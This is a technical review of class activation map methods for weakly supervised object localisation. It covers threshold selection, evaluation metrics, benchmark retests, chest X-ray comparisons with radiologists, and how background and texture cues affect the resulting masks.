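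Choosing each threshold by hand would require the hand-drawn masks that these projects are meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues instead trained a second network, using masks from CAM, to give scores near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. Any threshold between those two levels gives nearly the same mask. The second network raised the mean IoU over the classes (mIoU) from 54.3% to 62.1%, and using the image labels to rule out absent classes raised it to 65.3%. But the network still couldn't separate trains from rails or boats from water. Its training masks came from CAM, so it had little chance to learn that water isn't part of a boat.

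In *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation*, Zhai, Wu and colleagues (2023) choose a threshold for each image without using its true mask. For each threshold in a series, they run part of the network on the background outside the resulting mask, measure how strongly the class still activates there compared with the whole image, and add a penalty for the mask's area. They use the threshold with the lowest total.

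On the PASCAL VOC training images, this procedure raised CAM's mIoU from 48.8% to 49.5% and that of four other methods by 0.1 to 0.5 points. These gains are small, given how widely the best thresholds vary. The comparison doesn't include thresholds chosen with the true masks, so we can't tell whether the procedure missed the best thresholds or whether even those would have raised mIoU only slightly more. The procedure could also make some masks worse. If the network uses water as evidence for a boat, the procedure may favour a mask that includes the water, because excluding it would leave some of that evidence in the background.

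The best threshold also depends on what the mask is for. *AutoThreshold* trains a model to predict one threshold per image, and uses the same measure to choose the training targets and to evaluate the results. In the duck grid, the masks at 0.2 and 0.5 have the same IoU, but raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 increases precision from 2/5 to 1 and reduces recall from 2/3 to 1/3. The mask at 0.5 would be better for someone who wants a few pixels that are certain to show a duck.

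*Inter- and Intra-image Refinement for Few Shot Segmentation* (2025) uses CAM regions to collect typical features of an object, as part of a method for segmenting new classes from a handful of examples. The researchers tried an adaptive threshold, which usually fell between 0.2 and 0.5, but found that it mixed background features with those of the object, so they chose a fixed threshold of 0.7.

### When the true mask chooses the threshold

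Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, show roughly how good the masks can get when the threshold is nearly ideal. They trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI slices, and the best network was right 96% of the time. For each test image and heatmap method, they tried thresholds at every percentile from 70 to 97, which keep between 30% and 3% of the pixels, and used the true tumour mask to pick the best one. The chosen percentiles ranged from 71 to 96. They then removed regions smaller than 50 pixels and filled small gaps.

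They evaluated the masks with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. Like IoU, it runs from 0 to 1, but it gives higher values for partial overlap. For example, the duck mask at τ = 0.2 has an IoU of 1/3 and a Dice score of 2·2/(5 + 3) = 0.5.

| Method | Mean Dice | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.384 | 0.259 |
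| Score-CAM | 0.236 | 0.155 |

These scores are low, considering that the thresholds were chosen using the true masks. A new patient would have no true mask, so the results would probably be worse. The networks had also trained on tumour masks through a second output, which gave them more information about location than image labels provide. The limited range of percentiles may have lowered the scores for very small tumours, but a badly chosen threshold can't explain most of the error.

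Nguezet and colleagues mainly blame the coarse resolution of the heatmaps. That must be part of the reason, but Grad-CAM++ did much better than the other two methods even though all three used the same layer and therefore the same grid. Grad-CAM must also have lost a good deal of overlap by ranking the cells badly. Grad-CAM++ may do better because it ignores negative gradients. Bae and colleagues' masks similarly improved when they removed negative weights.

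## Scoring maps against annotated objects

The tumour masks in the last example scored badly even with near-ideal thresholds, but a reader can't judge from the score alone how bad the maps were. The same map can pass one test and fail another, and almost any map scores fairly well on a large object in the middle of the image.

### What each measure counts

The original tests of CAM and Grad-CAM measured localisation accuracy, which requires both the right class and a good enough box, usually one with an IoU of at least 0.5. A better classifier can therefore score higher even if its maps are no better. *Region-CAM* (2025) still uses this measure. GT-known accuracy (GT stands for "ground truth") removes this effect by computing the map for the true class, whatever the network predicts. Oh and Noh report both figures, so readers can see whether a gain came from the classifier or the maps.

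Both measures need a threshold. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, proposed trying every threshold on the test images and reporting the result for the best one:

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = max_τ (share of images whose box has an IoU of at least δ at threshold τ)

MaxBoxAcc thresholds the map at τ, draws a box around the largest remaining region, and counts the box as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the annotated box is at least δ = 0.5. MaxBoxAccV2 averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with the best τ for each. It also uses the best-fitting region instead of the largest, which is fairer to small objects but doesn't penalise false detections. A map that highlights a duck and a distant log scores as well as one that highlights only the duck.

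For datasets with masks, they use pixel average precision (PxAP). It lowers the threshold step by step from τ_1 to τ_L and computes precision and recall at each step, over the pixels of all test images together:

PxAP = Σ_l Prec(τ_l) · (Rec(τ_l) − Rec(τ_{l−1}))

In the duck grid, the highest threshold keeps only the head, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. The three water cells come next and leave recall unchanged. Adding the body raises recall to 2/3 at a precision of 2/5, and the lowest threshold marks the whole image, with a precision of 1/3. PxAP is therefore 1 · 1/3 + 2/5 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/3, or about 0.58. Because PxAP pools the pixels of all images, large objects count for more than small ones. The later version of the benchmark computes PxAP for each class and averages the results (mPxAP), so that at least every class counts equally.

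Mean IoU averages the overlap itself, so a box with an IoU of 0.49 scores almost as much as one with 0.51. However, it requires a threshold. Energy inside the mask, which needs no threshold, is the share of the map's total positive value that falls on the object. For the duck, that is 10 of 19 points. The pointing game uses only the map's highest cell.

Here are all these measures for three maps of the duck, treating the photograph as the whole test set:

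| Measure | Original map | Map with no weight on water | Same value in every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | Hit with probability 1/3 |
| Energy inside the mask | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mask IoU at the best threshold | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| PxAP | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| MaxBoxAcc, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MaxBoxAccV2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Removing the water doubles the mask's IoU but doesn't change either box score. The second map has a perfect energy score even though it misses the tail. The original map's IoU is no better than that of a map with no information, but its PxAP is somewhat higher because it ranks the head first.

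The map with the same value everywhere scores 0.33 on energy, IoU and PxAP because the duck fills a third of the image. If the duck filled a tenth, the map would score 0.10. This baseline is therefore higher when scores are averaged over a dataset of large objects than over one of small objects.

### Why tuning the threshold is supervision

Tuning τ on annotated images uses information that image labels don't provide. Although τ is a single number, its tuned value reflects how far the objects usually extend beyond the brightest part of the map, and it determines the size of every predicted mask.

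Annotations can also influence the choice of network. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports that localisation typically peaked early in training and then got worse, while classification kept improving. Choosing the epoch whose boxes best match the annotations therefore gives a different network from choosing the epoch that classifies best.

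Murtaza and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for CAM with a ResNet-50 on bird photographs. To set a threshold without annotations, they used Otsu's method, which splits a map's values into two groups so that the values within each group vary as little as possible.

| Network chosen by | Threshold chosen by | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Otsu's method | 33.0% |
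| Classification accuracy | Test boxes | 67.0% |
| Box accuracy | Test boxes | 70.4% |
| Box accuracy on separate images | Boxes on separate images | 69.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the threshold. Whether the boxes come from the test images or from separate ones matters much less, although the difference was almost 4 points for ADL. Otsu's method is only one way to set a threshold without annotations, and another rule might cause a smaller drop.

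Murtaza and colleagues suggest tuning on boxes drawn by other software. With boxes from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the internet, CAM reached 68.0%. It reached 68.9% with boxes from a region proposal network, which had learned to find objects from human-drawn boxes in other datasets. With selective search, which merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training, it reached only 22.8%. CLIP and the region proposal network had both learned about objects from other data, so tuning on their boxes is still a kind of supervision, though it avoids the work of drawing new boxes by hand.

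A simpler objection is that it might be better to use the CLIP boxes directly. They had a mean IoU of 68.8% with the human-drawn boxes on the validation images, whereas the best CAM network reached 56.7% on the test images. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different photographs.

### CAM against its successors

In papers that introduced methods for widening CAM's maps, the best reported localisation accuracy rose steadily between 2016 and 2019, from 49.4% to 62.3% on bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

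Choe and colleagues retested CAM under equal conditions with five of these methods: SPG, ADL, CutMix, Hide-and-Seek (which hides random patches of the training images) and ACoL (which erases the highest-scoring region and trains a second classifier on what remains). They trained each method with three networks (versions of VGG, Inception and ResNet) on ImageNet, the photographs of 200 bird species, and 100 classes from OpenImages.

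The researchers tuned every method on the same annotated images, with 10 per class for ImageNet, about 5 for the birds and 25 for OpenImages. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they drew 30 random settings for the learning rate, the map's resolution and any method-specific parameters. They trained a network with each setting, kept the one that located objects best in the annotated images, and scored it on separate test images. This took about 9,000 GPU hours, even though they used only a tenth of ImageNet's training images during the search.

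The comparison also included two baselines. One was the simple network mentioned earlier, trained directly on the annotated images. The other was the same blurry blob at the centre of every image.

| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | Birds (mPxAP) | OpenImages (mPxAP) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| SPG | 62.2 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 |
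| Hide-and-Seek | 62.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.7 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Training on the annotated images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Blob at the centre | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the later methods beat CAM overall, though some individual results were better than CAM's and others worse. Hide-and-Seek, for example, gained 3.5 points on the birds with ResNet but lost 4.9 with Inception. With max normalisation instead of min-max, CAM's mean rose to 65.7 and CutMix came out 0.2 points ahead, which is too little to change the conclusion. The last column is only a rough summary because it averages a box measure with a pixel measure.

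CAM scores 64.5, but the central blob scores about 50 without using the photograph, because people tend to put the subject in the middle. On the bird images, CAM and its successors often did worse than the blob when their settings were chosen at random.

Training on the annotated images gave the best mean by a wide margin. Part of the reason may be that masks and boxes show where the object ends, which image labels can't do when the background predicts the class better than parts of the object do. But much of the lead comes from the bird dataset, where 1,000 annotated images of different species are in effect 1,000 examples of the same kind of object. The lead also depends on the network, and with VGG it was only 0.8 to 1.6 points over CAM. Even a few annotated images per class come to 10,000 for ImageNet. For people with no annotations, Choe and colleagues recommend plain CAM because it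 is less sensitive to its settings than some later methods.

### How a fixed threshold produced apparent progress

Suppose a map has a value of 1 on the duck's head, 0.15 on the body and 0 elsewhere. At the usual threshold of 0.2, the mask contains only the head, and its IoU is 1/3. Taking the square root of every value raises the body to 0.39, so the mask now includes it and the IoU doubles to 2/3. The square root doesn't change how the map ranks the cells, and a threshold of 0.1 on the original map would have given the same mask.

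The later methods produce wider maps, which benefit from a fixed threshold in the same way. According to Choe and colleagues, ADL's maps tend to be especially flat.

Better classification also explains some of the apparent progress. Averaged over networks and datasets, classification accuracy was 67.3% for CAM, 70.1% for Hide-and-Seek and 69.6% for ACoL. Localisation accuracy counts these classification gains as better localisation. The older papers may also have compared their methods with a weak version of CAM. Choe and colleagues got a MaxBoxAcc of 65.3% for CAM with Inception on ImageNet, compared with 62.7% in the best earlier report.

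Another comparison on OpenImages tested CAM against six methods that compute gradients at individual pixels. The best of these, which averages the gradients as the image brightens from black to normal, scored 57.5 against CAM's 60.5. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM, but on these networks its maps would have matched CAM's except for the negative values.

### Where localisation from image labels stands in 2026

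Researchers still use this benchmark. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses Choe and colleagues' code to report MaxBoxAccV2 for the bird images, and treats SAT, a transformer-based method from 2023, as the state of the art. SAT's developers reported a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on the same images, which makes the problem look solved.

It isn't, according to Murtaza and colleagues. In their own run, SAT reached 92.14%, and the mean IoU of its boxes was only about 73%. MaxBoxAcc hides this because a box with an IoU of 0.501 counts as much as a perfect one. Stricter requirements bring out the difference, as a supplement by Murtaza and colleagues shows for the same bird photographs:

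| Required IoU | CAM | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 70.4% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 20.1% | 66.6% |

SAT improves on CAM for birds, most clearly under the strictest requirement. Progress on ImageNet has been slower, with MaxBoxAcc rising from 64.1% for CAM to 70.1% for SAT and mean IoU from 57.9% to 62.8%. These results also qualify the earlier finding that no method had beaten CAM, since the retest by Choe and colleagues covered methods only up to 2019 and included no transformers.

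More precise maps don't always get better scores. *TriLite* (2026), which produces finer maps than most methods, sometimes splits a bird into pieces when branches cross in front of it. The map correctly leaves out the branches, but each piece then gets its own box, and no box covers the whole bird. Drawing one box around all the pieces raised localisation accuracy by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Under a mask measure, leaving out the branches would have improved the original map's score, provided the annotators had left them out too.

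Other researchers add a few boxes to the training data, as the 2020 results would suggest. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), ordinary training gave a MaxBoxAccV2 of 58.8% on the birds. Adding boxes for all the training images raised it to 66.3%, and adding them for only a tenth of the images, 400 in all, raised it to 63.1%, more than half of that gain.

### Comparisons with radiologists on chest X-rays

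We can assume that people would score close to 100% on photographs of birds, but not on X-rays, so a map's score on X-rays means little without a human score to compare it with.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heatmap methods with three radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two other radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the ground truth. The three being compared outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. The researchers scored the radiologists and the heatmap methods by mean IoU and by the share of points that landed inside the ground-truth outline. They set the heatmap thresholds with Otsu's method, and thresholds tuned on validation masks led to similar conclusions.

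Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its mean IoU was 27% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% below. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For example, the classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, but Grad-CAM's mean IoU for them was 0.16 and its highest point was on the device only 36% of the time. The low IoU isn't surprising, because a map on a 14×14 grid can't follow a thin tube. The low hit rate is more worrying, because a hit doesn't require a good outline.

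The radiologists' own scores were modest, with a best mean IoU of 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly higher than theirs on two findings. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56% higher, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding. One possible explanation is that the radiologists found the right place but drew smaller outlines than the two radiologists whose masks served as ground truth, as Qiu's comparison of the two groups found. Their caution about the edges would then lower their IoU.

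The two measures can give conflicting results for the same image. One Grad-CAM map for fluid around the lung had an IoU of 0.078 but counted as a hit.

#### A large gain over a weak baseline

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) reports a big improvement on chest X-rays. The method looks for a small set of channels that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. It switches off groups of channels in turn, discards any group the prediction doesn't need, and stops when removing any single remaining channel would change the predicted class. The map is a weighted sum of the remaining channels, with more weight for those whose removal lowers the logit more.

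| Method | Mean IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.181 | 0.251 | 0.568 |
| LayerCAM | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.567 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.049 | 0.081 | 0.161 |

DD-CAM's IoU is about 4.4 times Grad-CAM's and 45% higher than the next best method's, but it is still low. On average, more than two thirds of the area DD-CAM highlights lies outside the radiologist's box.

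Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.060 is lower than the score from marking the entire X-ray, which would be roughly 0.08 because Qiu found that a typical annotated box in the same collection covers about 8% of the image. Qiu also tested Grad-CAM on these X-rays with the same type of network, a DenseNet-121. In that test, 57% of the boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, 35% reached 0.25 and 12% reached 0.5, so the mean was at least 0.14. The two studies trained their networks differently and may not have drawn their regions in the same way, but a gap of more than a factor of two suggests that Khadka and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM was unusually weak.

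The choice of layer may have inflated DD-CAM's reported 4.4-fold advantage over Grad-CAM on X-rays. On a DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should match at the layer that feeds the pooling. Their scores differ, which suggests that the maps came from somewhere else, perhaps from just before the last ReLU. DD-CAM may well be better than Grad-CAM, but probably by a smaller factor. Khadka and colleagues give neither a threshold rule nor a score for a region at the image centre, so readers can't check this from the published numbers.

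#### The same box in another place

Comparing a map with a central blob tests whether the map is better than a guess, but the blob can be much larger or smaller than the map's own boxes. Qiu used a stricter control on X-rays, which keeps each predicted box the same size but moves it to the centre of the image, moves it to a random place, or shifts it. If the moved box scores just as well, the map's position contributed nothing to the score.

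The enlarged heart was the only one of the eight annotated findings unsuitable for this test, because hearts are always in about the same place. Under the looser of Qiu's two overlap measures, a box in a fixed position was right every time. Of the other seven findings, CAM and Grad-CAM clearly beat their own moved boxes on only two to four, depending on the network and the measure. In Saporta and colleagues' X-rays, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8% under the looser measure, slightly below the 60.6% for its moved boxes.

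Radiologists can pass this test, beating their own moved boxes on four to seven findings out of seven or eight. The range is wide because the result depends on which group of radiologists counts as the truth and on how the boxes are drawn around separate patches. The maps seem to contain some real information about position, but for many findings a good part of the score probably comes from anatomy being in the same place in every patient.

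### What a localisation score should come with

Published scores for the same method can be more than ten times apart. Khadka and colleagues' IoU for Grad-CAM was 0.060, while *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 0.72 for Grad-CAM against radiologists' masks of lung tumours, with the highest point on the tumour in 91% of cases. The scans, networks and lesions differ, so both numbers could be right. To interpret either, a reader needs at least the following:

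- The threshold rule, together with the normalisation, the way of drawing boxes and the required IoU. These interact. When Qiu raised CAM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%.
- Who chose the threshold, and on what data. This includes the number of annotated images and whether any of them were test images. The same goes for the choice of training epoch and layer.
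- The score of a blob or box at the image centre under exactly the same rule. If objects are nearly always in the same place, as in medical scans, the method's own boxes moved elsewhere are a better control.
- The size of the objects as a share of the image, preferably with separate scores for small and large ones. Coarse maps tend to produce masks that are too large for small objects, which limits the IoU even when the position is right.

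## When background, texture or object parts carry the evidence

A map that accurately shows which regions the network used fits the mask badly whenever those regions don't match the object's extent. The network may rely on the water around a duck, the texture of its feathers or its head alone.

### When water predicts ducks better than feet do

The earlier example of a boat's mast and the water around it was based on a lemma by Choe and colleagues. They call the content of a patch, such as water or a duck's feet, a cue, and assume an ideal map that gives each patch the exact probability of the label "duck" given its cue. A threshold that recovers the duck perfectly then exists if and only if

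p(duck | foreground cue) / p(duck | background cue) ≥ 1

for every pairing of a foreground cue with a background cue. The published lemma has a misprint that puts the foreground cue in the denominator as well, which would make the ratio 1 in every case. The proof uses the background cue there.

The proof is short. If every foreground cue has a higher probability than every background cue, a threshold between the two groups separates them. If some background cue has a higher probability than some foreground cue, no threshold can, as with the water and the mast. (Exact ties would need separate treatment, but Choe and colleagues assume that the probabilities vary continuously, so ties practically never occur.)

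Bayes' rule shows where these probabilities come from:

p(duck | cue) = p(duck) · p(cue | duck) / [p(duck) · p(cue | duck) + p(no duck) · p(cue | no duck)]

Suppose 10% of the training photographs show ducks. Feet fill 1% of the patches in duck photographs and 0.5% of the patches in the others, which include geese and gulls. Water fills 40% of the patches in duck photographs and 5% in the others. Then

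- p(duck | feet) = 0.1 · 0.01 / (0.1 · 0.01 + 0.9 · 0.005) = 0.18
- p(duck | water) = 0.1 · 0.4 / (0.1 · 0.4 + 0.9 · 0.05) = 0.47

Water is eight times as common in duck photographs as in the others, while feet are only twice as common. A cue's rank in the map depends only on this ratio, so water, which predicts "duck" much better, ranks above feet. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet therefore keeps the water too.

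Choe and colleagues suggest two ways to change the order. One is to add photographs of water without ducks, and the other is to collect duck photographs that show more of the feet and less of the lake. With invented figures for both:

| Training photographs | Feet (duck / other) | Water (duck / other) | p(duck given feet) | p(duck given water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% / 0.5% | 40% / 5% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
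| More water without ducks | 1% / 0.5% | 40% / 30% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Closer views of ducks | 4% / 0.5% | 20% / 5% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Either change gives feet a higher probability than water. In the second row, this happens once water fills more than 20% of the photographs without ducks, because water is then less than twice as common with ducks as without them. Adding photographs without ducks would also lower the share of duck photographs below 10%, but that lower share reduces both probabilities without changing their order.

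Choe and colleagues also describe the problem informally, saying that duck photographs contain more lake than feet. That condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the problem, which depends on how rarely the background cue appears without a duck. In the second row of the table, water is still 40 times as common as feet in duck photographs, but it predicts ducks less well. If nest boxes filled only 0.2% of the patches in duck photographs and 0.01% of the patches in others, p(duck | nest box) would be 0.69, well above the figure for feet, even though feet are five times as common as nest boxes in duck photographs.

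The lemma is about perfect masks. When its condition fails, the best mask from thresholding can still be nearly right, or it can be far off. Suppose the rest of the duck fills another 19% of the patches and scores above the water, while all other background scores below the feet. In the original example, a threshold just above 0.47 leaves out only the feet, so the IoU is 19/20 = 0.95. Lowering the threshold to include the feet also includes all the water, and the IoU falls to 20/60 = 0.33. The best possible IoU would be much lower than 0.95 if the duck's body also scored below the water.

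*Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Zhu, She and colleagues, 2021) shows a real map that scores a tree trunk higher for "woodpecker" than the bird's own tail, so no threshold can separate the whole bird from the trunk. It attributes this to average pooling, which mixes object and background features, and to the lack of training images that show only background. The second explanation is slightly too simple, because photographs of other classes, such as a squirrel on a trunk, can also teach the model that a trunk doesn't imply a woodpecker.

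### Boats, trains and their surroundings

*The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* reports more than 45% of background pixels labelled as train, in addition to the almost 70% labelled as boat quoted earlier. Trains, like boats, nearly always appear in the same surroundings. Both figures are for the output of Kolesnikov and Lampert's segmentation network on the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images, not for the CAM maps that the network used as hints.

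It is also unclear what these two percentages are measured against. They can't both be shares of all the background pixels in the collection, because they add up to more than 100%. They may refer only to the background in photographs of boats or of trains, or they may mean that 70% of the pixels labelled "boat" were really background. On either reading, boats are a hard class, since the network's IoU on the test images was 23.6% for boats and 38.4% for trains, compared with a mean of 51.7% over all classes.

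The study also suggests that the kind of training image matters more than the number. A related method had added web photographs of every class, which improved results for some classes, such as bottles, but barely changed them for boats and trains. This would make sense if most of the new boat photographs also showed boats on water. The researchers instead added about 10,000 photographs of scenes that often accompany boats or trains, but removed any that contained the objects themselves. They report improvements of up to 26% for boats and 20% for trains over the same method without the scenes. We would expect this from the lemma, although the study didn't measure how well water or rails predicted the labels before and after adding the scenes.

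### Swapping the background

We can measure how much a classifier depends on background by moving objects to other backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They cut out the objects with an automatic segmentation tool and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. They also removed the objects and filled the gaps with tiles of the surrounding background.

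Networks trained only on backgrounds reached an accuracy of around 40% to 50%, when guessing would give 11%. So the backgrounds alone contain a good deal of information about the class. Ordinary training makes some use of it, as the results for two ResNet-50 networks show:

| Test photographs | Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
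| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The difference between the second and third rows is the fairest measure of background reliance, because the cutting and pasting is the same in both. This gap is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained the generally smaller gaps after ImageNet training, but found no evidence for either.

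For the ImageNet network, pasting the object onto a background of the right class lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, more than twice the further drop from switching to a background of a random class. The cause may be imperfect outlines or unnatural combinations of object and scene. The paper also reports that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. These are images that the network classified correctly in the original but got wrong once the object was on a random background. Some of those failures probably came from the pasting, so the 35% figure may be too high.

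They also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This result shows how badly a classifier can fail when someone picks the background to mislead it, but it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Even the most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for only 52% of the other objects.

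Training on objects with random backgrounds made the network depend less on the background. Its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%, although it did somewhat worse on the original photographs. In two example photographs, its heatmaps highlighted more of the object than the ordinary network's did. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare the heatmaps with masks, so we don't know how much better thresholding them would have worked.

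*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), a more recent study, seems at first to find much less reliance on the background. It tests CLIP by grouping similar patches of an image, blocking the network's attention to one group at a time, and recording how much the match with the class name weakens. Based on a comparison of the resulting maps with object masks, it attributes only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background and 46.6% to confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape.

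But when they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have altered the objects too, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

The two results are compatible, because a network can rely on the background without making errors. In ordinary photographs, water usually indicates the right class. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, that CLIP identified correctly from the surrounding water, but such a photograph would still produce a bad mask. We can therefore infer little about the quality of the masks from the share of errors due to background, or about boats from one average over all classes.

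### Do convolutional networks rely on texture?

Even a network that uses only the object may respond more to the object's surface than to its outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, popularized this idea with a test using pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The 1,280 pictures covered 16 categories and came from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks tested had classified the source photographs correctly.

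People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The networks mostly chose the texture:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This network chose the shape in 81% of its matching answers, so the preference for texture depends on the training images and isn't built into the architecture.

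#### What the critics found

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the repainting put the texture on the background as well as on the object. If a cat fills 15 of 49 grid cells, elephant skin can add to the elephant logit in all 49 cells, while the cat's shape can add to the cat logit only in those 15. Average pooling then favours texture for the same reason that it dilutes the evidence for a small duck. The textures also contained colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

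Whitening the background reduces texture bias but doesn't remove it for every network. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that with a completely white background, vision transformers chose shape 70% to 80% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 preferred shape only slightly.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with a simpler one, measuring how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is missing. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% after shuffling a 3×3 grid, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% after shuffling a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up parts of the object. With the 6×6 grid,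 people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, so training mattered a good deal here too. The researchers concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about this criticism. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) support it in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They made separate images for shape and texture, checked that people could recognise both, and scored networks by how high each ranked the correct class among all 1,000. Texture's share of ResNet-50's combined score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, images with only one cue test whether a network can recognise that cue, and a network that recognises both may still prefer texture when they conflict.

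Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reach the opposite conclusion from Burgert and colleagues. They argue that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing, so a larger loss of accuracy doesn't prove greater reliance on shape. To compare distortions on one scale, they measured how much each one mixed up the 16 categories in a fixed set of hand-designed image features. They used blur to remove texture and a smooth warp to disrupt shape. When blur and warp mixed up the categories equally, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

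The choice of distortion may explain part of the disagreement. On one of Burgert and colleagues' measures of edge preservation, their smoothing filter scored 0.86 and a blur like the one in the 2026 study scored 0.58 (an unchanged image scores 1). So blur removes a fair amount of local shape along with texture. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't separate the two perfectly.

This dispute over texture and local shape matters less for masks than it seems to, because both fit into small patches and a mask needs the whole outline. A network that keeps 83% of its accuracy when the outline is gone probably relies little on the outline, so its map may not mark it.

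### How texture could spoil a map

A convolutional filter that responds to fur also responds to anything that looks like fur, anywhere in the image. Suppose a "fur" channel has an activation of 4 in a cell full of cat fur, 3 on a shaggy rug, 2 in a cell on the cat's outline that is half wall, and 0 on the cat's eyes and nose. If this is the only channel with a weight for "cat", any threshold that keeps the outline also keeps the rug, and no threshold above zero keeps the eyes and nose. Later layers can correct some of these errors by using what surrounds the fur, but they learn to do so only if it improves classification.

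A network's reliance on texture could plausibly make its CAM masks worse, but this is an inference. No study seems to have measured directly how that reliance affects the overlap between a network's CAMs and true masks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) calls the analysis of shape and texture bias "underexplored" even for networks trained to segment images.

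*Exploiting Shape Cues for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Kho, Lee and colleagues, 2022) attributes CAM's concentration on small parts, such as cats' faces, to texture bias. Its segmentation network, trained on image labels, has a module that suppresses features in patches resembling their neighbours, because such patches are likely to be texture. The network then uses the remaining features, mostly edges and other distinctive places, to help draw its masks. On the PASCAL VOC training images, this raised mean IoU from 42.7% to 53.0%, and a version of IoU that counts only pixels near outlines from 18.2% to 28.3%.

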